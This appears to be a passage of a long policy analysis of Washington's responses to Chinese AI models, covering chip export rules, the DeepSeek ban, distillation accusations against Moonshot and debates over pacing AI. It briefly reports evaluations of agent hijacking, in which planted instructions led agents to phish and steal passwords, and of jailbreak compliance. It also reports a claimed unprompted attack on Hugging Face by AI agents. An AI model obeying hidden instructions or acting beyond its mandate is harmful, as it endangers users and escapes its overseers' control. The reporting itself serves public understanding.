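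The H200 was a much bigger concession than the H20. It does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, nearly seven times the H20's 148 trillion. Its score on the Commerce Department's processing measure is 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the limit of 4,800 that the department set in 2022. Trump justified the decision by citing jobs, manufacturing and revenue, and neither R1 nor any other Chinese model was the reason for it.

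Ten days later Trump signed the annual defence act, which contained the only federal law of 2025 aimed at DeepSeek. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* (AGORA) gives the Pentagon 30 days to require the removal of any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and bars contractors from using such AI in work for the Pentagon. The defense secretary can allow exceptions for research, testing, intelligence work and critical missions. Another section requires the director of national intelligence to write guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence systems.

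The ban applies automatically only to DeepSeek and High Flyer. For other companies, the secretary only has to consider issuing guidance. Moonshot and Alibaba were therefore not automatically banned, though by December Moonshot had a better model than DeepSeek. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the ban too broadly, as also covering AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in general.

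The law applies to DeepSeek's models wherever they run, including on an American contractor's own servers, so it goes beyond the original worry about data. Some evidence suggests that the weights themselves carry a risk. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran R1 on its own computers and found that it was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics such as the Uyghurs or Falun Gong. Moolenaar took this as proof that a Chinese-controlled model treats Beijing's enemies differently, but CrowdStrike couldn't establish the cause.

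The table lists the main steps of 2025 and R1's part in each.

| Date | Step | What became of it | Did R1 cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Hawley's decoupling bill | Proposal only | Yes, at least the timing |
| From late January | Bans on government devices | In force | Yes |
| April | Licence requirement for the H20 | In force for three months | Partly. The idea was older |
| April | House committee's report | Recommendations | Yes |
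| May | End of the chip-diffusion rule | Controls loosened | No |
| July | Promise of H20 licences | Controls loosened | No. Part of a trade deal |
| July | AI Action Plan | Official policy | Not the plan, but probably some of its contents |
| Summer | Draft rules against Chinese open models | Blocked | Probably |
| September | CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek | Published | Yes, through the Action Plan |
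| 8 December | Permission to sell the H200 | Controls loosened | No |
| 18 December | Ban in the defence act | Law | Yes |

The steps that R1 clearly caused and that took effect were easy for Washington to take. They cost Nvidia nothing and put no pressure on the supply of rare earths from China. The government dropped the H20 restriction, which cost Nvidia a lot of money and put that supply under pressure.

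### CAISI's verdict on DeepSeek

CAISI published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models on 30 September. Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That was true of cybersecurity, but much less so of several other subjects. These are the percentages of tasks solved on eight of the benchmarks, as CAISI listed them that December:

| Benchmark | Best US model | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
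|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 75.0 |
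| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

The best American model on each test was either GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. It solved over 80% more tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's newest model at the time, on the two cyber tests, but was only about one point ahead on MMLU-Pro. The comparison with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, is more awkward for Lutnick, because V3.1 beat it on six of the eight tests and lost only on the two cyber tests. A company that wanted to download a model and run it itself therefore had good reason to choose the Chinese one.

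CAISI also challenged DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap. It found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the model as GPT-5 mini. Cost per task is a better measure than price per token, because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs many more tokens for each task. But GPT-5 mini came out more than six months after R1, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether R1 was cheap in January, when it frightened investors.

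The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which a model working for a user reads a web page or message containing an attacker's hidden instructions. R1-0528, an updated R1 and the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, was 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

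The hijacking result matters more for most customers because the victim is the person or company using the model. The 94% figure mostly concerns what a malicious user could do, and such a user can often remove the safeguards from an open-weight model anyway.

On censorship, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. In a later test with more questions, it found that R1-0528 agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese. The House committee said that DeepSeek altered or suppressed its answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases. This figure measures something different from CAISI's, because a model that refuses to discuss Taiwan would count towards it without having endorsed any particular claim.

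CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January, to about 11 times the earlier level. But its figures imply that gpt-oss had at least twice as many downloads in its first month as R1 did in its first month. American developers could evidently win users back when they published their models' weights.

### Did R1 show that export controls had failed?

People used R1 to argue for opposite policies. Critics of the chip export controls said the controls had failed, because they were meant to keep China away from the frontier and DeepSeek had nearly reached it anyway. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi replied that DeepSeek had used chips Nvidia designed to stay just below the limits, so Washington should lower the limits.

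The timing weakens the critics' argument. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. R1 was therefore a test of the 2022 rules, which had a known loophole, rather than the stricter 2023 rules. Data centres use their chips for years, so any effect of the 2023 rules would have shown up mostly in later models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective, had also named the American embargo on high-end chips as a major obstacle for the company.

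DeepSeek's efficiency may also not have been purely a Chinese response to scarcity. Nvidia records that Moolenaar released in January 2026 show Nvidia engineers helping DeepSeek get more out of its H800s. At the time, DeepSeek was an ordinary customer and was not on any American blacklist. Moolenaar called the help a way around the controls, but chipmakers normally give large customers this kind of support.

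The critics were right that the Biden administration had promised the largest possible lead and that a Chinese lab had come within about four months of OpenAI's first reasoning model. But to show that the controls had failed altogether, they would have needed to know how close DeepSeek would have come with unlimited chips, which they couldn't learn from R1.

The case for tightening export controls was also weaker than it looked, because Washington had closed the H800 loophole 15 months before R1 and a ban on the H20 wouldn't have stopped DeepSeek from training V3. The better argument for restricting the H20 was that it would make it harder for Chinese companies to train future reasoning models like R1 and to serve them to millions of people. Developers train these models by having them generate huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones, and the H20 is well suited to generating answers.

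If DeepSeek had smuggled chips, on the other hand, the remedy was enforcement, since lowering the limit does little to stop people who already ignore it. The evidence of smuggling in the January letter was thin. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi noted that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue although most of the chips went elsewhere. That figure is based on where Nvidia sent its bills and doesn't show that the chips ended up in China.

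Both sides could probably have kept their positions if R1 had been a poor model. Supporters of the controls could have said that the controls were working and should stay, and critics could have said that China was no threat and that Nvidia was losing sales for nothing.

Huang and Lutnick drew a third conclusion, that America should sell China good chips so that Chinese developers would keep using Nvidia's software instead of switching to Huawei's hardware. Chinese companies' rush to buy H20s suggests that they were still far from ready to switch, but also that they valued the chips highly. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI specialist at a Washington advisory firm, warned in July that a million H20s could greatly narrow the American lead or even end it.

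A fairer test of the controls would have been whether Chinese labs fell further behind as their H800s aged. The government made that test much harder to run by promising H20 licences in July and H200 sales in December.

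## What did Washington do after Kimi K3?

Kimi K3 was the second Chinese model to alarm Washington, eighteen months after DeepSeek R1. Within a week of K3's release on 16 July 2026, officials had accused Moonshot of stealing American technology and were discussing sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on Chinese models. By September they had shelved the toughest of these ideas. The most important measure to take effect was a November rule on renting American chips abroad, probably prompted more by a spy scandal involving Nvidia than by K3.

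### The distillation complaint before K3

American companies and officials had accused Chinese labs of copying American models since DeepSeek R1 came out in early 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI warned lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to reproduce its models through distillation. The same month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which one busy programmer could reach, so the practice is hard to spot by looking at accounts one at a time.

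The White House took up the complaint on 23 April, when Kratsios wrote in a memo that organisations based mainly in China were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American frontier models. The government would tell American companies about distillation attempts, help them to coordinate, and work with them on better defences (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*). It would also "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. This was the only step that would have punished anyone, and Kratsios didn't specify how it would do so.

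The House Foreign Affairs Committee had gone further the day before, when it advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the government to assess distillation attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a follow-up by the think tank IAPS to its own earlier proposal, recommended linking the issue to chips as well. A lab that has collected millions of Claude's answers still needs a lot of computing power to train on them.

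China's embassy in Washington objected to "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies and said the country's progress came from its own effort and international cooperation. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai saw the memo as part of a new round of technology controls, prompted by American unease about Chinese open-source models.

### From the launch to early August

Moonshot released K3 on a Thursday, and demand was so heavy that the company soon paused new subscriptions. *What will the White House do about China's new AI models?* (Nusca, 2026) described the episode as "the shock of DeepSeek R1 all over again". Over the weekend, Trump's circle first responded by blaming American companies. David Sacks, who was leaving his job as the White House's AI chief, complained about "woke lobotomized models" and said that Anthropic was making the country less competitive. Sriram Krishnan,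 who had argued against restrictions in 2025 and had since left the White House, praised a venture capitalist's call to let the free market work.

On Monday 20 July, Axios reported that K3 had revived the previous year's attempts to restrict Chinese open models. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times relayed the details in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026). Officials who wanted restrictions had grown more vocal, and some opponents, such as Krishnan, had left. But one of Axios' sources expected something "slower and more durable" than a ban: procurement rules, threats to use the Entity List, and public pressure on American companies that used Chinese models.

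Most of the formal accusations and threats came on or around Wednesday 22 July. Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's leading public model, and had obtained restricted Nvidia chips. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. A spokesperson told The Information that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was formally investigating the use of such chips by Chinese firms, including Moonshot. The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reports that 179 American start-ups wrote to the administration on 22 July to argue against a ban.

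By Thursday Trump himself was threatening to block American access to Chinese models, as DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported. Beijing called the accusations baseless and the threats "technological bullying". On Friday Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to defend open models.

Moonshot published K3's weights on Monday 27 July, which made a ban much harder to design. For the previous eleven days, K3 had been available only through Moonshot's own service, so an order against one company could have cut off nearly all American users. Now anyone could download a copy, and a ban would have to cover every company that hosted or used the model.

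On 3 August, Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that K3 had squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. The government had made its accusations and opened an investigation, but it was still debating the rest of its response.

### Did Moonshot distil Claude?

Moonshot probably did train on Claude's answers, but it is unlikely that this accounts for most of what K3 can do.

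Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at CFR, pointed to two signs of distillation: K3's responses often identify it as Claude, and its language closely resembles Fable's. The first sign is weak on its own, because any model trained on internet text written by Claude might pick up the name. Anthropic's account records, which led it to name Moonshot in February, are stronger evidence, but they come from the company making the accusation and concern models older than Fable.

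The dates also limit what Fable could have contributed. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, only 37 days before K3. That was long enough to collect a large number of answers and use them in post-training, but hardly long enough to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch. If Kratsios was right about Fable, Moonshot must have used it to improve a model that was already mostly finished. (It could have used older versions of Claude earlier on.)

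McGuire, who supports tough measures, agrees that distillation replaces only part of the training process. Chan (2026) argued in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* that the gap between K3 and the best American models was too narrow for distillation alone to explain, and that Chinese labs had a lot of talent and resources of their own. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, made the same point to DW. She compared distillation to teaching pupils to pass tests on a subject they don't fully understand.

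Even partial copying could matter commercially. McGuire worries that American companies won't be able to justify spending billions of dollars on a frontier model if a competitor can get much of the benefit free. The companies making the accusation are also losing customers to cheaper Chinese models, which is a reason to want more evidence than they have published, though the accusation may still be true.

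### The chips in Thailand

Kratsios said in a post that Moonshot had obtained servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell line, which the United States doesn't let companies sell to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026).

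Kratsios stated as fact that Moonshot had access to the chips, but said only that it had "likely" used them to train K3. McGuire left out that qualifier a few days later, saying the White House had said that Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand. Moonshot hasn't disclosed which chips it used, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). Alibaba and Huawei soon had K3 running on their own chips, but that is little evidence of how Moonshot built it, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one.

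It was also unclear whether using chips in Thailand broke the law. Selling GB300 servers to Moonshot would plainly have violated the export rules, but renting them to Moonshot might not have. Since October 2023 companies had needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS hadn't said whether this covered a Thai data centre that kept the chips and sold computing time, and many companies assumed that it didn't. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's biggest importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

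BIS had encouraged that assumption. It had advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider didn't ship anything to the user. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law to regulate such rentals, according to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In November BIS changed its position and said that the 2023 rule had covered rentals all along. If a court disagrees, Moonshot's use of rented chips in Thailand may have been legal.

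### How a ban would have worked

The New York Times reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, spent several weeks debating the options with Bessent and Lutnick. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* lists sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. Officials also considered new Commerce Department rules and limits on which models federal agencies could use.

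Sanctions or a blacklist would have hurt Moonshot by cutting it off from American suppliers and perhaps from banks. They wouldn't have removed K3 from American servers, because anyone who has the weights no longer needs Moonshot. A rule for cloud companies could have removed it. Such a rule would have worked better against K3 than against the small Chinese models that fit on an office computer, because K3 is too large for most customers to run on their own machines, so they have to use a host.

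McGuire's proposal combined three measures:

1. The Commerce Department would use its supply-chain powers to stop businesses from buying access to models directly from Chinese AI companies.
2. It would use the same powers to stop American cloud companies from hosting the models.
3. It would use export controls to prohibit anyone, anywhere, from running Chinese models on American AI chips.

Private individuals who downloaded a Chinese model wouldn't face prison. McGuire said that the United States had already banned Chinese cars and routers on security grounds, and argued that models that write the software for cars and routers could be just as dangerous. An owner can retrain an open-weight model to remove a hidden tendency to write unsafe code, but has no reliable way to check that the retraining worked.

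The third measure would have been by far the most ambitious. An Indian or French cloud company that owned Nvidia chips would have had to refuse to run K3 for its own customers, and American officials would have had to find out if it ran the model anyway. Chinese analysts told Zhang that restrictions would be hard to enforce, partly because American companies benefited from the Chinese models. McGuire nevertheless predicted that the United States would ban the models within a year.

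### Why the administration held back

Many start-ups built their products on Chinese models because these were cheap and easy to adapt, so a ban would have raised their costs. Their group, the Little Tech Association, wrote in a letter that losing access would "function as a tax on intelligence" and protect the big American labs from competition.

Larger companies were on both sides. According to the New York Times, OpenAI and Anthropic had cited national security in pressing for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that the two labs, both preparing to go public, would persuade the White House to protect their position in the market. They countered that open models speed up innovation and help defend against cyberattacks. Nvidia started an alliance for open security tools, which grew from a handful of members to more than 230. Huang told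 Axios that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models. Nvidia had an obvious interest in this, since it sells chips to almost anyone who runs a model, whoever built it.

Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry", with security arguments added to what was mostly a struggle over money and market power. That seems broadly right about the lobbying, but a security argument can be true even if a company profits from it.

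The companies' public positions were also closer than this account suggests. OpenAI joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and 20 other companies in an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. It told the New York Times that the progress of Chinese models was a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness. Anthropic didn't sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Neither company's statements ruled out restrictions on Chinese models alone, which is what officials were discussing. McGuire said that nobody in Washington was trying to ban open weights as such.

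Sacks, whom Trump still listened to, wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop" and that the United States would keep winning if it avoided unnecessary rules. Xi Jinping was also due in Washington in September, and industry officials told the New York Times that they expected no hard measures before then. It is hard to say whether the visit or the lobbying mattered more, because both pushed in the same direction. More meetings were planned after September, with Trump due to visit China in November and the two leaders due to meet again at the G20 in Florida.

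The administration decided to concentrate on making American models more competitive. The first list it published after that, in August, named 15 technologies as critical to national security but left out open-weight AI, which was not a promising sign for open models. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House science office also still had to produce an AI plan. The government can support technologies that aren't on the list, and the AI Action Plan had already endorsed open models. Still, the visible progress in the autumn came from companies. Tom's Hardware noted in late November that Inkling 2 Mini, from the American start-up Thinking Machines, had caught up with one of Alibaba's smaller open models on the Artificial Analysis index.

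### Xi's visit in September

Xi arrived at the White House on 24 September for his second summit with Trump that year. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, hold talks on AI in November, and extend their trade truce by two months, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) described technology competition as one of the difficult questions they left unresolved.

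Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years. Independent testers had estimated the lead over K3 at about one and a half months to six months. Trump cited the lead as a reason not to share technology with China or slow down. But if he believed it was that long, he also had little reason to risk the truce over K3.

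### The fight over rented chips

Some of Trump's officials had been trying to restrict Chinese access to chips abroad since before K3. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump approved action against suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China in May, in August and on 5 November, and that each time Lutnick's department failed to carry it out. Caputo and Curi interviewed six people with knowledge of the discussions.

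Much of the argument concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips. BIS began investigating the company in 2024 and later passed the case to the Justice Department. Megaspeed said there was no evidence that it had illegally exported chips to China.

On 5 November, Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the US trade representative pressed Lutnick to act, first in the Situation Room and then in front of Trump. Lutnick warned that controls would "start a trade war with China", and the others replied that China was already doing what he feared. Trump told them to go ahead. Nothing had happened by 11 November, when Caputo and Curi published their account. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick, but on 13 November Bessent complained on television that "Commerce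 has the pen". He said that four departments and agencies had wanted Megaspeed on an export-control list for months, according to Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

Two days later BIS issued a rule on renting chips. Unusually for an agency, BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Trump left for Asia the next morning and told reporters that he understood "both sides" and would make a decision, although the rule had already been published. *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026) presents this as a sign of how divided his administration was.

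K3 was one of several causes of the rule. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had described the rental loophole in 2024, and Trump gave his first approval two months before K3. Kratsios's post then provided a famous example of the problem. Officials were already drafting a rule before the Nvidia scandal, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. The scandal made it much harder for Lutnick to keep resisting, and the rule came out within days.

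### What the November rule does

The rule took effect on 19 November. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. The same applies to customers from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million in "total processing performance", the department's measure of computing power.

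An H200 scores 15,824 on that measure, so the threshold equals about 758 H200s. DeepSeek's training run for V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which compute at about the same speed. On 758 of them, the run would have taken five months, and K3 is a much larger model than V3. But Moonshot recommends a minimum of 64 chips to run K3, so 758 would be enough for 11 copies. The rule therefore makes it hard for a Chinese company to train a frontier model on rented chips without a licence, but still lets it serve a modest number of users.

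BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that are linked and share work. A Chinese company might still rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected ones. That could help it serve more users, but would be much less useful for training, which requires chips to exchange data constantly.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting to Chinese customers above the threshold, it needs permission, even if it bought the chips for another purpose. Sellers must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and treat a refusal to provide information as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

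Companies also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. The same rule formally abolished most of Biden's chip-diffusion rule, including its controls on exporting model weights, which the Trump administration had never enforced.

BIS may have to defend its authority in court. It can argue that the licence applies to chips, which it clearly has the power to regulate, but the rule comes close to regulating a service that BIS had said it could not regulate. Enforcement also depends on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Lutnick, opposed the controls. Congress has started to press him. Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick* cites a report that he agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December. Chan told the Washington Post that he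 doubted Beijing would react strongly, since its more influential officials wanted to wean China off Nvidia chips anyway.

The table separates what officials threatened, did and dropped.

| Measure | Threatened or proposed | Done | Dropped or stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation bill | Introduced 15 April | House committee advanced it, 22 April | – |
| Sanctions on Chinese AI companies | 22 July | – | Shelved before September |
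| Trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models | July | – | Shelved before September |
| Ban on US cloud firms dealing with them | July | – | Shelved before September |
| Investigation of Moonshot's chips | – | BIS confirmed it in July | – |
| Support for American open models | Summer | – | Not on the August list of critical technologies |
| AI incident channel with China | – | Agreed in September | – |
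| Export blacklisting of Megaspeed | For months before November | – | Not done by 13 November |
| Licences for chips that Chinese firms rent abroad | Drafted before the Nvidia scandal | In force 19 November | – |

### Early effects on Chinese labs

By late November, Chinese labs were reportedly having trouble. Tom's Hardware cited a Reuters report that Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai's GLM models, had delayed its planned releases because it had less access to advanced chips. It also cited Bloomberg reporting that some data centres in Asia now had spare computing power.

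The spare capacity is the more convincing sign, because it suggests that Chinese customers had left or that data centres had turned them away. A lab can delay a model for many reasons, and a chip shortage is less embarrassing to admit than disappointing results. Existing providers also had until February to get licences, so the rule can't have directly caused a delay in November, though data centres may have acted early to avoid trouble with Washington. Nusca had also reported in July that Zhipu had built a one-gigawatt data centre with only Chinese chips. If Zhipu was still short of computing power, those chips weren't a sufficient replacement for Nvidia's.

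DeepSeek reportedly had a different problem. American labs now hide more of their models' reasoning, and in October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, so a lab that relied on copying would have less to work with. The companies built these defences themselves, though the government had promised in April to help.

DeepSeek is also moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's new Rubin chip can do 50 quadrillion operations a second when running a model, and Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion. It would take about 25 of the Huawei chips to match one Rubin on that measure.

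## How large a lead would let the United States regulate or slow its own AI?

American officials restrict China's access to chips to protect a lead in AI, but they rarely explain what the lead is for. One possible use is to give the United States time to regulate or slow its own AI. If Chinese labs are eight months behind, American labs could in principle spend eight months on safety testing or complying with regulation and still be level with them. The leads that testers measured in 2026 would cover a delay of two or three months, though the lowest estimates would barely do so. They wouldn't cover a delay of a year or more unless Chinese labs slowed down too.

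### Amodei's budget of time

The best-known version of this argument comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for "pacing", or deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI develops. His first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

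Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, quotes Amodei as saying that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian states, chiefly China. If they slow down "by more than this amount", he argues, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists how he would do so: restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against distillation.

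In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law instead. The law would include a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could later make the wait much longer. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

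Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, describes two futures. In the one Anthropic prefers, Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China does not match an American model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the worse one, Chinese labs are only a few months behind and China puts its models to use faster. Anthropic thinks a close race would push companies to skip safety tests and make governments afraid to regulate. It also expects safety talks with China to go better if the United States is far ahead.

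Anthropic would benefit commercially from much of this. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked for limits on everyone's speed.

Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" of work on making models safe could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of 12 to 24 months, Anthropic's target, would allow time for that work, but the lead in 2026 was much shorter.

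### Sacks's opposite conclusion

David Sacks thinks the United States can't spare even a month of its lead. In June, he argued against an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts," he said, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

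The day after Kimi K3 came out in July, Sacks called its results "concerning". He complained about local bans on data centres and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* describes these remarks as a possible reply to Anthropic, which had proposed five weeks earlier letting the government block unsafe models.

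A week later, after K3 had done badly in British and American cyber tests, Sacks wrote that the "Kimi Panic" needed to stop. According to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), he argued that American models were still ahead, that the gap was even larger when unreleased models were counted, and that Trump's light regulation was working.

Sacks first cited K3 as a warning that regulation would lose the race, then as evidence that light regulation was winning it. The two statements are compatible, because he was warning about rules that Washington hadn't adopted. Since those rules weren't in place, K3 isn't evidence that regulation had hurt the United States. The federal scheme for sharing advanced models with the government before release was voluntary and only weeks old. Other people also used K3 to support their own causes. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy,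 according to TNW's *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"*.

Sacks has a better point about open-ended rules. The delay from a 60-day wait is known in advance, but an approval process could easily take longer than anyone planned. The same objection applies to Amodei's proposal, which would let an agency extend the wait.

### "How far ahead is far ahead?"

On a trip to Washington, Qian heard from several people that the United States needed stricter export controls to get further ahead and so be more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concluded that in practice the answer was always "the larger, the better". If so, insisting on getting ahead first can block regulation indefinitely, because no lead will ever be large enough. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) put similar questions to Amodei,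 asking which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last.

Anthropic's 12 to 24 months is the nearest thing to an answer. But it is a target for the lead, and Anthropic doesn't say that the United States should begin to slow down once it gets there. (Amodei, to be fair, wants to start pacing now.)

Some evidence suggests that the argument that regulation would let China get ahead doesn't depend on the size of the American lead. In 2018, when few people thought China was close, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used the Chinese threat to resist regulation since then.

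Qian thinks the argument persists because people who accept that Chinese models are behind still fear that China has some other advantage that will soon show. She examines three possible advantages in the inputs to AI development.

Of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-trained AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. These figures are good evidence against a brain drain from the United States, but weaker evidence about new graduates. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that more and more of China's top researchers are staying at home.

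China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Qian argues that extra power is of little use without advanced chips. That seems right if the United States delays its AI by only a few months. Over several years electricity could matter more, since local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 American projects, mostly data centres, in the first quarter of 2026.

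**Data.** Only about 1.1% of the text on the web is in Chinese, and Chinese platforms keep much of their content to themselves, so labs in both countries train on largely the same material. Raw text also matters less than it did. Qian cites SemiAnalysis' estimate that pre-training, the stage that uses raw text, took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and is projected to take 7% by late 2026, while post-training's share rises from 5% to 55%. Post-training needs specialised data, and China's industry for producing it is still young.

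This evidence suggests that China has no hidden advantage large enough to change the result of a two- or three-month delay, though it doesn't prove that China can't catch up.

### How pacing looks from Beijing

Chinese officials and state media saw Amodei's September essay as an attempt at containment. The Foreign Ministry dismissed it as fearmongering, and the Global Times called it a Cold War playbook, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times accusing Amodei of trying "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

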